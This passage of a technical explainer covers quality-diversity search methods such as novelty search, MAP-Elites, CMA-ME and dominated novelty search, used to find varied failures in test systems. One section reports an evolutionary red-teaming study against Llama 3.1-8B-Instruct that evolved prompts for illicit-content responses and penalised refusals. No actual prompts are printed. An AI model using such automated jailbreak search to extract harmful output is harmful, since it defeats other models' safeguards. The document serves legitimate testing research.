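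Novelty search can also use much of its budget on differences that don't interest the tester. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared it with random sampling for finding distinct behaviours in groups of simple robots. On average, novelty search found only slightly more. When the descriptor came from an image-recognition network never trained on swarms, random sampling always did better. The researchers suspect that novelty search spent much of its time on behaviours that had new descriptor values but didn't look new to a person.

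### What the descriptor leaves out

In the maze experiments, novelty search also worked with both coarser and more detailed descriptions of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into grids and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. A four-by-four grid, with only 16 distinguishable behaviours, made the search about three times slower, but it still did much better than fitness-only search. Recording the robot's position 200 times during each run, which gives a descriptor with 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search.

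With fitness as the descriptor, the search did much worse, solving the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor gives two robots the same value if they are equally far from the goal, even if they are at opposite ends of the maze. A tester would make the equivalent mistake by using severity as the only descriptor. Hutter and Legg's method of selecting by fitness level has the same drawback.

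Kistemaker and Whiteson, in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011), classify pairs of candidates by whether they have the same behaviour and whether they have the same chance of producing successful descendants. This helps explain why a coarse grid can work while fitness as a descriptor often fails. Robots in the same part of the maze usually have similar prospects, so grouping them loses little. Fitness can group a stepping stone with a dead end, and the search may then lose the stepping stone.

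A descriptor can also make irrelevant variety look like progress. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a descriptor that records which way a maze robot faces at the end. A robot could produce every possible value by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze. Similarly, if a tester describes requests to an in-car assistant by their length, novelty search could find requests of every length that all fail for the same reason.

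### Adding severity back

Several methods keep the search for novelty but restrict it to useful candidates. The simplest sets a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate must meet before it can become a parent. For example, requiring a severity of at least 0.3 in the eight scenarios keeps all three failures (the lorry crash and both cyclist crashes) and one near miss, in which the car brakes in time behind a lorry.

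Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, report that this method solved two maze tasks more consistently than either novelty search or fitness-only search. They also note that the search is effectively random if no candidate meets the criterion at the start, and that if the criterion is too strict, most mutations violate it and waste tests. Choosing a good criterion requires knowledge of the problem. A strict criterion could also exclude the early van scenarios that lead to the hidden-cyclist collision, which is the same weakness that fitness-only search has. Gomes and colleagues address some of these problems by gradually raising the required fitness during the search.

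Another option is to rank scenarios by a weighted sum of fitness and novelty. Le Tolguenec and colleagues define this score as φ × fitness + (1 − φ) × novelty, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, the top four of the eight scenarios are the lorry crash, both cyclist crashes and the harmless van. This works well here partly because the two scores have similar ranges. If novelty scores shrink as the archive fills, the same weight will gradually favour fitness more.

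A search can also treat novelty as a second objective and prefer candidates that no other candidate beats on both novelty and severity. This avoids choosing a weight, but it doesn't guarantee that every failure class survives. In the eight scenarios, the lorry crash scores higher than either cyclist crash on both severity and novelty, so it ranks ahead of them. The harmless van and the harmless queue rank alongside the lorry crash because both are more novel. Gomes and colleagues note that, in a deceptive maze, this approach did only marginally better than novelty search alone. DeepJanus, a tool for testing deep learning systems, nevertheless uses a similar combination of objectives.

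Novelty search with local competition, also by Lehman and Stanley, counts how many of its nearest neighbours a candidate beats on fitness, and treats this count and the novelty score as two objectives. Suppose the first cyclist crash were the only cyclist crash among the eight scenarios. With *k* = 2, its nearest neighbours would be the harmless pedestrian and the harmless van, and it would beat both. The lorry crash also beats both of its neighbours, so the two crashes get the same local score even though they differ in severity.

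Local competition therefore protects a less severe failure from a more severe one of a different kind. It still depends on the descriptor and on *k*, and a candidate's neighbours change whenever the population does. When both cyclist crashes are in the population, each ties with the other, so it beats only one of its two neighbours. MAP-Elites avoids shifting neighbourhoods by dividing the descriptor space into fixed cells and keeping the fittest candidate in each.

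### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Software testers have long used a simpler form of novelty search. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of a program's code each input runs. If an input reaches a part that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer stores it and later mutates it to make new inputs. It discards most other inputs, but saves any that crash the program. The descriptor is the set of code locations an input reaches. An input counts as novel if it reaches a new location, so testers don't need to define a distance or choose *k*.

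Saving inputs that run new code is very effective when a program checks its input in stages. Suppose a bug lies behind a check for a specific four-byte code at the start of a file. Guessing all four bytes at once would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average. If the program compares one byte at a time and runs new code after each match, the fuzzer can save each partial match and continue from there, even though partial matches don't crash the program. It then needs about 256 attempts per byte, or 1,024 in total, not counting mutations to other parts of the file.

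Running new code doesn't necessarily expose a new bug. This is why the fuzzer in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* counted so many crashes as unique when a handful of bugs caused nearly all of them. Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, which typically runs the same code whether it recognizes a cyclist or misses one. Testers have to base the descriptor on what the network computes or how it behaves instead.

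## How does MAP-Elites keep the worst example of each kind?

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) stores the first candidate it finds of each kind, as a coverage-guided fuzzer does, but replaces it when it finds a fitter one of the same kind. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described the algorithm in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, and it is still widely used. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, lists two prominent examples: Meta's search for adversarial prompts against its Llama 3 model, and Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that discovers new mathematical results.

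### The algorithm

The simplest version has eight steps:

1. Choose the features that make up the descriptor, divide each one into ranges, and create an empty grid with one cell for every combination of ranges.
2. Generate some random candidates and run the system under test on each. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its descriptor, and keep only the fittest one per cell.
3. Pick one of the stored elites at random, giving each the same chance.
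4. Copy it and mutate the copy, or cross it with another elite.
5. Run the system on the new candidate and record its fitness and descriptor.
6. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
7. Store the candidate if the cell is empty or if its elite has a lower fitness. Otherwise, discard the candidate.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until the evaluation budget runs out, then return all the elites.

The search can't control which cell a new candidate will land in, and a child often lands in a different cell from its parent. Some cells may stay empty, either because no input can produce the behaviour they represent or because the search never finds one that does.

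### The eight scenarios in four cells

Cutting speed and direction at 0.5 sorts the eight driving scenarios into four cells. If the search evaluates them in order, it keeps these elites:

| Cell | Scenarios | Elite | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, from ahead | 1, 4 | 1: hits a lorry (type A) | 0.9 |
| Slow, from the side | 2, 3, 7 | 2: hits a cyclist (type B) | 0.7 |
| Slow, from ahead | 5, 6 | 5: stops behind a queue | 0.2 |
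| Fast, from the side | 8 | 8: passes a waiting van | 0.1 |

Scenario 3 is as severe as scenario 2, but a new candidate must be strictly fitter to replace an elite, so scenario 2 stays.

Suppose the search now produces another slow cyclist crash, with a severity of 0.75. It replaces scenario 2. The search then produces a fast lorry crash with a severity of 0.85. MAP-Elites discards it because the stored lorry crash has a severity of 0.9, even though the new one is more severe than anything in the other three cells. Lorry and cyclist crashes can't displace each other as long as they fall in different cells. A hundred copies of the lorry crash would still fill only one cell, whereas under truncation selection the copies pushed out every cyclist crash within three generations.

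Every cell now holds a candidate, so the archive's coverage is 100%. Its failure coverage is only 50%, because two of the four elites are harmless. Its QD-score, the sum of the elites' fitness values, is 0.9 + 0.75 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.95.

MAP-Elites keeps the worst example in each cell, but even with a well-chosen descriptor, a cell is not the same as a failure class. If the car hits a pedestrian straight ahead at high speed with a severity of 0.95, that crash replaces the lorry crash, although the two may need different repairs. A cyclist crash at a speed of 0.6 would replace the harmless van, leaving two cyclist crashes in the archive.

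### Comparison with a fitness-ranked population

| | Fitness-only population | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes with whom? | Every candidate competes with all the others | A new candidate competes only with the elite in its cell |
| Who can reproduce? | Mainly the fittest candidates | Every elite, with equal probability |
| When does a candidate disappear? | When enough fitter candidates of any kind exist | When a fitter candidate lands in the same cell |
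| What does the search return? | The fittest candidates, possibly all of one kind | The fittest candidate found in each cell, including harmless ones |

*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two algorithms can differ only in that MAP-Elites adjusts the scores before choosing survivors. In each cell, the fittest candidate keeps its fitness as its score, and all the others get minus infinity. Scenario 3, a crash with a severity of 0.7, then ranks below scenario 8, a harmless drive with a severity of 0.1, because scenario 8 is the only candidate in its cell.

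MAP-Elites also draws parents from a wider range of candidates. Roulette-wheel selection among the four current elites would pick the lorry crash 46% of the time and the harmless van 5% of the time. MAP-Elites picks each elite 25% of the time, and two of the four are harmless, so half of its new tests start from a harmless scenario. In a large grid where most cells hold harmless behaviour, the share would be much higher. Harmless elites can be stepping stones to severe failures, but this may not happen often enough to justify the tests that start from them.

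Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a fitness-only search on simulated soft robots. Fitness was the distance a robot travelled, and the descriptor was its share of stiff material and the share of the available space it filled. The grid had 16,384 cells, and each method had about 1.4 million tests. MAP-Elites filled far more cells, and the two methods' best robots did not differ significantly in fitness. But in the cells each method filled, the robots from MAP-Elites fell further short of the best known for those cells. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* attributes this to spreading the same number of tests over many more cells. These results are preliminary, since only five to eight runs per method had finished. If the same happens in failure search, an elite may be much milder than the worst failure of its kind.

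### Containers and selection rules

Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, describe a QD algorithm as a container, which stores candidates and determines which ones to keep, and a selection rule, which chooses parents. MAP-Elites uses a grid as its container and selects parents uniformly at random. A tester can change either part separately, for example by keeping the grid but choosing parents by novelty.

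A fitness-only genetic algorithm also fits this scheme if a grid records the best candidate in each cell while the algorithm breeds from its own population. Cully and Demiris included this combination when they compared methods on three simulated robot tasks. It did badly on variety, and on the third task, in which a six-legged robot had to find different ways to walk straight, it had the worst coverage of all the methods, although it also found the fastest gait. Sorting the results of a fitness-only search into cells therefore doesn't turn it into MAP-Elites. Methods that chose parents from the whole container generally had better coverage and higher total fitness.

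Qin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization*, add a third part, mutation, which is how a search makes new candidates. Most variants of MAP-Elites change the container, the selection rule or the mutation to solve a particular problem.

### The number of cells

The number of cells in a grid is the product of the number of ranges for each feature. Ten ranges per feature give 100 cells with two features, but a million with six. A search that runs 4,000 tests could fill at most 0.4% of the larger grid.

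The number of cells also sets the balance between variety and severity. If the grid is so fine that nearly every new candidate lands in an empty cell, the search keeps nearly everything, and severity has little influence on what survives. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) describes the opposite extreme, where MAP-Elites has a single cell and becomes a simple hill climber, keeping one candidate and replacing it only with a fitter one.

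They tested this on a six-legged walking robot, using archives of between 10 and 100,000 cells. The fastest gait was about equally fast in archives of up to 10,000 cells, but significantly slower with 100,000. They then removed one of the robot's legs and checked whether each archive contained a gait that still worked. Archives with 10,000 cells did best, and those with 10 did worst.

Failure searches often run far fewer tests than these experiments. With 4,000 tests, a 10 × 10 grid allows 40 tests per cell on average, while a 100 × 100 grid allows fewer than one. Small grids can still be useful. Mouret and Clune used 64 cells and a few hundred tests per run to find how high a real, flexible robot arm could reach at different horizontal positions. MAP-Elites found good arm positions across the whole range, while random sampling and a systematic grid search did poorly in parts of it. The data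 were too preliminary for statistical tests.

A search can also start with large cells and split them later. In the soft-robot experiments, the grid grew from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 cells during the run. Large cells give early candidates more competition, but two different failures may share a cell, and the search could discard one before the split.

### Voronoi cells for many features

Vassiliades and colleagues replaced the grid with a fixed number of irregular regions called Voronoi cells. Their algorithm, CVT-MAP-Elites, scatters many random points across the descriptor space, groups them into *k* clusters and uses the middle of each cluster as the centre of a cell. A candidate belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. The tester chooses *k* directly, however many features the descriptor has.

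In a maze task with 200,000 tests per run, they described each robot by its position at one or more points along its path. A typical run filled these shares of the available cells:

| Features | Cells in the grid | Share of grid filled | Share of 5,000 Voronoi cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | Too many to store | – | 36% |

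These percentages make the grid look worse than it was. Half a percent of a million cells is about 5,000 stored robots, more than the 2,000 that the Voronoi version stored with 20 features, and both versions reached the goal about equally well. The six-legged robot gives stronger evidence that the grid does worse with more features. With six features, both versions found gaits of 0.47 metres per second. With 12 features, the grid had 531,441 cells and its best gait fell to 0.21 metres per second, while the version with 10,000 Voronoi cells still reached 0.45.

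Describing candidates by many features is still difficult with Voronoi cells. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) points out that if the number of cells stays fixed, each cell covers more of the space as features are added. With 24 features, 10,000 cells are equivalent to fewer than two ranges per feature. A small mutation then rarely reaches a new cell, and quite different failures may fall into the same one. The tester also has to know the possible range of each feature in advance, and some cells may represent combinations that can't occur.

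### Choosing parents

Uniform selection becomes less focused as the archive grows. With 5,000 elites, it picks even the most promising one only once in 5,000 tests on average. Cully and Demiris therefore introduced a curiosity score, which rises by 1 when an elite's child enters the archive and falls by 0.5 when the search discards the child. Elites with higher scores are more likely to become parents. On the task with different walking gaits, uniform selection needed 20,000 batches of tests to reach a certain total fitness. Selection by curiosity needed 13,500 batches with a grid and 11,000 with a gridless archive.

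Choosing the most severe failures as parents more often can reduce variety without producing more severe failures. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection in *From Admission to Retention*, using dominated novelty search, a QD algorithm without a grid. When the fittest candidate was about seven times as likely to become a parent as the least fit, the QD-score was about the same as with uniform selection. When it was about 22,000 times as likely, the QD-score fell by 44% in an archive of 1,024 candidates and by 64% in an archive of 4,096. In the larger archive, coverage dropped from nearly 100% to 52%, while the highest fitness hardly changed.

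Failure discovery motivated this study, but the experiment used a standard simulated robot, so the numbers may differ for real failures. The study's results don't contradict those for curiosity, because Calamita and colleagues did not use curiosity to choose parents. They wanted signals available before a candidate has had children.

### Making new candidates

Random mutations of a fixed size can make unusual behaviour hard to reach. Suppose one feature of the descriptor is the average of 50 numbers in the encoding, each between 0 and 1. This average lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in almost 99% of random candidates, so the outer cells stay empty. Mutating a few numbers at a time changes the average only slightly.

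Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) address this in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* with CMA-ME, which adapts the size and direction of its mutations. It builds on CMA-ES, which optimises only for fitness. CMA-ES draws each batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the most successful ones. CMA-ME runs one or more of these searches, called emitters, and stores their results in a shared grid.

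The most useful type of emitter in their experiments ranks candidates by what they add to the archive. Candidates that fill an empty cell come first, followed by those that beat an existing elite, in order of how much they improve on it. For example, if scenarios in which the cyclist sets off earlier keep filling empty cells, the emitter produces more of them. When a batch adds nothing to the archive, the emitter restarts from a random elite.

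Fontaine and colleagues compared the algorithms on strategies for the card game Hearthstone. They tried 50,000 strategies in each run, and the descriptor was the average number of cards in the player's hand and the average length of the game.

| Algorithm | Best win rate | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES (fitness only) | 43.4% | 16.5% | 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.2% | 30,122 |
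| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.9% | 63,396 |

On a simple mathematical function with a single peak, CMA-ES found the best solution, but CMA-ME filled about four times as many cells. The number of cells CMA-ME fills depends heavily on how its emitters rank candidates. On the same function, emitters that ranked candidates only by fitness filled 10% of the cells, compared with 14% for CMA-ES. CMA-ME also needs candidates encoded as continuous numbers, so it suits driving scenarios with speeds and distances, but a tester can't apply it directly to the wording of a prompt.

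Crossover is simpler and works with more kinds of encoding. Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith (2026) argue in *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* that gradual mutation spreads useful features too slowly through a large archive. Their method copies whole segments from two elites into one child. Adding it to a standard mutation method increased the QD-score by 4.6% and 11.3% on two simulated robots but made no clear difference on a third. In a driving test, a child could combine the poor visibility of one crash with the timing of another.

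The search can also use a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises fitness fastest, but only if the tester has access to the system's internals and fitness changes smoothly with the input. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested several gradient-based methods on a task that builds a picture out of coloured circles. A version of MAP-Elites that used only the gradient of fitness filled 0.2% of the cells. CMA-MEGA, which also uses the gradients of the descriptor's features and can therefore move directly towards other cells, filled 4.5%.

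### Archives without a fixed grid

An unstructured archive stores a candidate if its nearest stored neighbour is further away than a chosen distance. If the neighbour is closer, the archive compares the two and keeps only one. The tester must choose the distance but doesn't need to know the range of each feature. A distance that works well in one region may be too large or too small in another.

Early versions also tended to lose unusual candidates, because a slightly fitter candidate nearer the middle of the descriptor space could replace one at the edge. With repeated replacements, the archive covered less of the space. Cully and Demiris reduced this problem by requiring a new candidate to be a minimum distance from its second-nearest neighbour as well, and by limiting how much novelty can be lost for a gain in fitness.

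Dominated novelty search, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs neither cells nor a minimum distance. It gives each candidate a new score, the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours among the candidates that are fitter than it. The fittest candidate of all gets an infinite score. The search then keeps a fixed number of candidates with the highest scores. With *k* = 1, the eight scenarios score as follows:

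| Scenario | Severity | Distance to the nearest more severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1: hits a lorry | 0.9 | Infinite |
| 2: hits a cyclist | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 3: hits a cyclist, later start | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| 5: stops behind a queue | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 6: follows a tractor | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 8: passes a waiting van | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 7: passes a pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 4: brakes behind a lorry | 0.3 | 0.10 |

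An archive with four places keeps all three crashes and the queue. Ordinary novelty search lost both cyclist crashes. Here both survive because they are equally severe, and only a more severe neighbour counts against a candidate. If scenario 2 were slightly more severe, the score of scenario 3 would fall to 0.10 and the tractor would replace it.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared the method with MAP-Elites on three simulated walking tasks. The method had a significantly higher QD-score on two of them, where part of the grid was useless because some combinations of features were impossible. On the third, where the grid matched the possible behaviours well, the two methods did about equally well.

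However, the method gives a weaker guarantee than MAP-Elites. Calamita and colleagues note that it re-ranks all candidates every generation, so a candidate can lose its place because of changes anywhere in the descriptor space. In MAP-Elites, only a fitter candidate in the same cell can replace an elite.

Soft QD, which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also proposed in 2025, replaces cells with a smooth measure of how well a set of candidates covers the descriptor space. Each candidate contributes most at its own position and less further away, in proportion to its fitness. Because the exact measure is hard to calculate, their algorithm, SQUAD, maximizes an approximation:

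Σ *f*ᵢ − Σ √(*f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ) exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/γ²)

The first sum is the total fitness of all candidates. The second subtracts a penalty for each pair, which grows as the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between the two candidates shrinks. A larger γ extends the penalty to more distant pairs, which increases variety but tends to lower fitness.

Suppose γ² is 0.1 and the set already contains the lorry crash and the first cyclist crash, which gives a total of about 1.6. Adding the second cyclist crash raises the total by only 0.07, because it is close to the first. Adding the harmless queue raises it by 0.20. Like MAP-Elites with four cells, the method favours a harmless scenario of a new kind over a second version of a serious crash.

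On a mathematical test problem with four features, CMA-MEGA and a related method, which both use cells, did slightly better than SQUAD, but with 16 features SQUAD had the highest average QD-score. SQUAD needs gradients for both fitness and the descriptor, so it is better suited to an image classifier whose internals the tester can access than to a black-box simulator.

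## What makes two failures different in kind, and how is variety counted?

All these archives, with or without cells, keep two failures apart only if their descriptors differ. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), an overview of the field, notes that the choice of descriptor determines the shape of the collection a search returns. A tester can take the descriptor from the input, the system's behaviour, the resulting harm or the underlying fault, and two failures that are alike by one of these may differ by another.

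### Input, behaviour, harm and fault

Suppose an invented in-car assistant has two faults. It ignores the word "without", and it misreads opening hours after midnight. Three requests make it fail:

| Request | Input (topic) | Behaviour | Harm | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "Find me a restaurant without nuts" | Restaurant | Names an unsuitable place | Allergic reaction | Ignores "without" |
| 2: "Any car park without a height limit?" | Car park | Names an unsuitable place | Damaged roof | Ignores "without" |
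| 3: "Find me a restaurant open after midnight" | Restaurant | Names an unsuitable place | Wasted trip | Misreads late opening hours |

A tester would count two kinds of failure by topic, one by behaviour, three by harm and two by fault. Topic and fault give the same number but pair different requests. With topic as the descriptor, requests 1 and 2 fill two cells, although one repair would stop both failures. Requests 1 and 3 share a cell, although they need different repairs. MAP-Elites would keep only the more severe failure in that cell, so the tester might never learn about the midnight fault.

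Input descriptors, such as the topic of a request, take the least compute because they are available before the assistant runs. If the cell for hotels is empty, the search can generate a request about hotels. But the topic contains no information about what the assistant did.

Behaviour descriptors require running the system. A driving simulator already records speeds and positions, but the tester of a language application has to decide which properties of an answer to record. In the table, the behaviour description is too coarse to distinguish the three failures. A more detailed one could record which condition the assistant violated.

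Image classifiers have an obvious behaviour descriptor, the wrong label. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) counts how many different wrong labels each testing tool provokes. This count soon reached its limit on CIFAR-10, an image set with only ten classes, because most tools provoked errors in all ten. The researchers therefore added an entropy score, which rises as failures spread more evenly over the labels. Even a perfectly even spread could come from a single fault, because a classifier that fails in poor light might mislabel objects of every class.

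Harm is useful for deciding what to repair first, but it depends partly on circumstances outside the system, such as whether a passenger has an allergy. It also tends to overlap with severity. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) found that the alignment between descriptor and fitness affects how well different QD algorithms perform. In an extreme case, if a tester used impact speed as the descriptor and also calculated severity from it, each cell would hold crashes of nearly equal severity, and there would be little point in looking for the worst one.

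### Estimating faults in a neural network

The fault behind a failure would often be the most useful descriptor, because engineers repair faults, but nobody knows the fault until someone has diagnosed the failure. Even for ordinary software, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) note that counting bugs accurately typically requires extensive manual work by experts.

For neural networks, researchers also disagree about what a fault is. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a definition of a fault as a network's inability to do its task because of a human mistake in development or training. Under that definition, one batch of mislabelled training images would be one fault, even if it caused errors on very different inputs. *CAFD* (2026), which presents a way to find faults in image classifiers, defines faults as distinct root causes of failures and estimates their number by clustering the misclassified images.

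*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes this kind of clustering. An image-recognition network turns each misclassified image into 512 numbers, and the researchers add the true and predicted labels. They compress the result to fewer dimensions, then run an algorithm that groups images in dense regions into clusters and sets isolated images aside. For one classifier of handwritten digits, this produced 85 clusters from 9,270 misclassified images.

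The researchers then tested whether a cluster behaves like a fault. They retrained each of two classifiers once for each of its ten largest clusters, each time using the original training data plus 85% of the images in that cluster. The original classifiers had misclassified every image in every cluster.

| Classifier | Correct on the rest of the same cluster | Correct on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
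| 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

The gap suggests that the clusters capture something about causes. But retraining on one cluster left about a third of its held-out images wrong and corrected more than a quarter of the images in other clusters, so these clusters are much less separate than bugs in ordinary code. Some of the improvement in other clusters may come from retraining itself, because two training runs rarely get exactly the same images wrong. Retraining without the extra images would show how much.

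### Hand-made categories, embeddings and learned descriptors

Testers can count faults by clustering after the search, but the search needs a descriptor while it runs. Hand-made categories, such as topic and tone of voice, are easy for a person to read. If the cell for rude requests about hotels is empty, the tester knows exactly what is missing. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies QD to sounds, points out that such categories require expertise and may miss important relationships. It adds that trained classifiers, another common source of categories, can inherit biases from their training data.

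A language model can do some of this design work. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to choose four moments in a simulation, such as the first contact between gripper and object, and to write code that extracts information about them. A tester could apply the same method to the log of a driving simulator. The categories are still hand-made, but they reflect the language model's assumptions instead of the tester's.

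Text embeddings can measure variety without categories. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. This works for any prompt and takes little compute, but requests with similar meanings can trigger different faults, as the two restaurant requests in the table do.

A search can also learn a descriptor from its own results. AURORA, a QD method, trains a model to compress each candidate's sensor data into a few numbers and uses these as the descriptor. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) tested it on a simulated air-hockey task and examined how much the puck's path varied when it ended in the same place. The researchers concluded that the learned descriptor could capture more kinds of variety than a hand-made one because it took several features of the data into account.

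However, Qin and colleagues warn that a learned descriptor can emphasise superficial variation or noise and ignore subtle differences that matter. In driving tests, changes in the background might dominate the compressed data, while a half-second delay in braking hardly affects it. The descriptor's values are also hard to interpret, so a tester can't tell from an empty region which kind of failure is missing.

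### Learning from human judgements

Another approach is to ask people which failures are alike. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people often find it hard to define a descriptor or assign exact values, but much easier to say which of several candidates are most similar.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, turn such judgements into a descriptor. A person sees three candidates and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the answer is the second, training minimises this loss:

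*L* = max(0, *m* + *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂) − *D*(*z*₁, *z*₃))

Here *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ are the candidates' positions in the learned descriptor space, *D* is the distance between two of them, and *m* is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 0.1, and the first candidate is 0.5 from the second and 0.3 from the third. The loss is 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.3, so training moves the second candidate closer to the first and the third further away. The loss reaches zero once the second is closer than the third by at least the margin.

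Early judgements mostly compare poor candidates, and the features that distinguish those may not distinguish better ones. The method, QDHF, therefore collects new judgements during the search and updates the descriptor. In a task where a robot arm must reach many positions, the final archive scored 56.4 out of 100 with updates and 31.8 when the descriptor was learned only once, at the start.

In the robot arm experiment, however, a program simulated the human answers by comparing the positions of the arms' endpoints. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a descriptor from consistent answers. People would disagree with one another more often. They also judge what they can see, and two crashes that look the same on video may have different causes.

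### Four ways of grouping prompts

A search that forms groups needs both a similarity measure and a rule for turning similarities into groups. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested how these two choices interact. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Their searches evolved prompts for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and used speciation to group similar prompts and choose parents from the groups.

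Researchers compared two similarity measures. The first is the distance between text embeddings from the MiniLM model. The second uses a model trained on natural language inference (NLI), which estimates whether one text implies another. This measure treats two prompts as similar only if each appears to imply the other.

The grouping rules were leader-follower, which compares a new prompt with the fittest member of each species, and incremental DBSCAN, which links prompts that are close together. Under incremental DBSCAN, if prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in one species even if A and C have little in common.

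Combining the measures and rules gives four configurations. For comparison, Shelar and Desell added a search without species, which chose parents from the whole population. They ran all five searches ten times each, with 2,000 evaluations per run and the same 50 starting prompts. Fitness was the score that OpenAI's moderation model gave the response for illicit content, reduced by 15% if the response was a refusal.

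Before these runs, the researchers applied the four groupings to an archive of 3,139 prompts from earlier searches and counted how many prompts were placed in a species about a different topic. The off-topic figures below come from that archive, and the other two columns are medians over the ten runs.

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Off-topic prompts | Species at the end | Fitness of the top 50 prompts |
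|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader-follower | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Incremental DBSCAN | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| NLI | Leader-follower | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| NLI | Incremental DBSCAN | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |
| None (reference) | None | – | – | 0.60 |

The 80.6% rate results from chaining. The NLI measure found fewer similar pairs than the embeddings did, but its links connected 61% of the archive into a single chain, compared with 11% for embeddings. The NLI measure did far better with the leader-follower rule, which doesn't form chains, so the result depends on both the measure and the rule.

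The differences in fitness are much less certain. Shelar and Desell calculated 95% intervals only for the difference between incremental DBSCAN and leader-follower under the same similarity measure. The estimated advantage of incremental DBSCAN was 0.050 with embeddings (−0.113 to 0.215) and 0.156 with NLI (−0.004 to 0.315). These estimates need not equal the gaps between the medians in the table. Both intervals include zero, so either rule could be better. Shelar and Desell calculated no interval for comparisons with the reference search, so its low median of 0.60 is only weak evidence that speciation finds more severe failures.

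These comparisons also do not isolate the effect of the grouping rule. Leader-follower sets some prompts aside and never uses them as parents, while incremental DBSCAN keeps all of them in the population. This could explain part of any difference in fitness.

Shelar and Desell measured the variety of the top 50 prompts with MPNet, an embedding model that none of the searches had used for grouping. Variety fell during the search in every configuration. The intervals for the difference between the two rules again included zero (−0.025 to 0.122 with embeddings and −0.113 to 0.066 with NLI). Having more species did not consistently make the best prompts more varied.

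The topics of the most successful prompts differed between the two configurations. In the top fitness band, from 0.9 to 1.0, embeddings with incremental DBSCAN had 21 species covering 20 topics. NLI with incremental DBSCAN had 70 prompts outside any species, covering only seven topics. Of those 70 prompts, 34 traced back to a single starting prompt about SQL injection, a way of attacking databases. Both configurations had the same median fitness, so a tester who looked only at fitness would have missed this difference. But these counts describe what the prompts ask for, and prompts on 20 topics could still exploit the same weakness in the model.

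### Five counts of variety

Coverage, failure coverage and the QD-score all come from the cells of an archive: the share filled, the share holding a confirmed failure and the elites' total fitness. Two other common measures look only at the failures:

- **A distinct-failure count** is the number of failure classes under a stated definition, such as one class per fault.
- **A text-overlap score** measures how much the wording of the failures has in common. A simple version divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both, then averages over all pairs.

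Suppose two searches test the in-car assistant on a grid with six cells, one each for restaurants, car parks, hotels, chargers, museums and pharmacies. As before, a severity of 0.5 or more counts as a failure.

Search A fills all six cells. Requests 1 and 2 from the earlier table are failures with a severity of 0.6 each, and the other four elites are near misses at 0.4. Search B fills only three cells, but each holds a failure with a severity of 0.8, and each failure comes from a different fault. The assistant misreads late opening hours in "Find me a restaurant open after midnight", ignores public holidays in "Find me a hotel open on Christmas", and picks a pharmacy in Paris, Texas, for "Find me a pharmacy open in Paris".

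| Measure | Search A | Search B | More varied or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 6/6 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | A |
| Failure coverage | 2/6 = 33% | 3/6 = 50% | B |
| QD-score | 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.8 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | A |
| Distinct faults | 1 | 3 | B |
| Text overlap (lower is more varied) | 2/11 = 0.18 | 4/10 = 0.40 | A |

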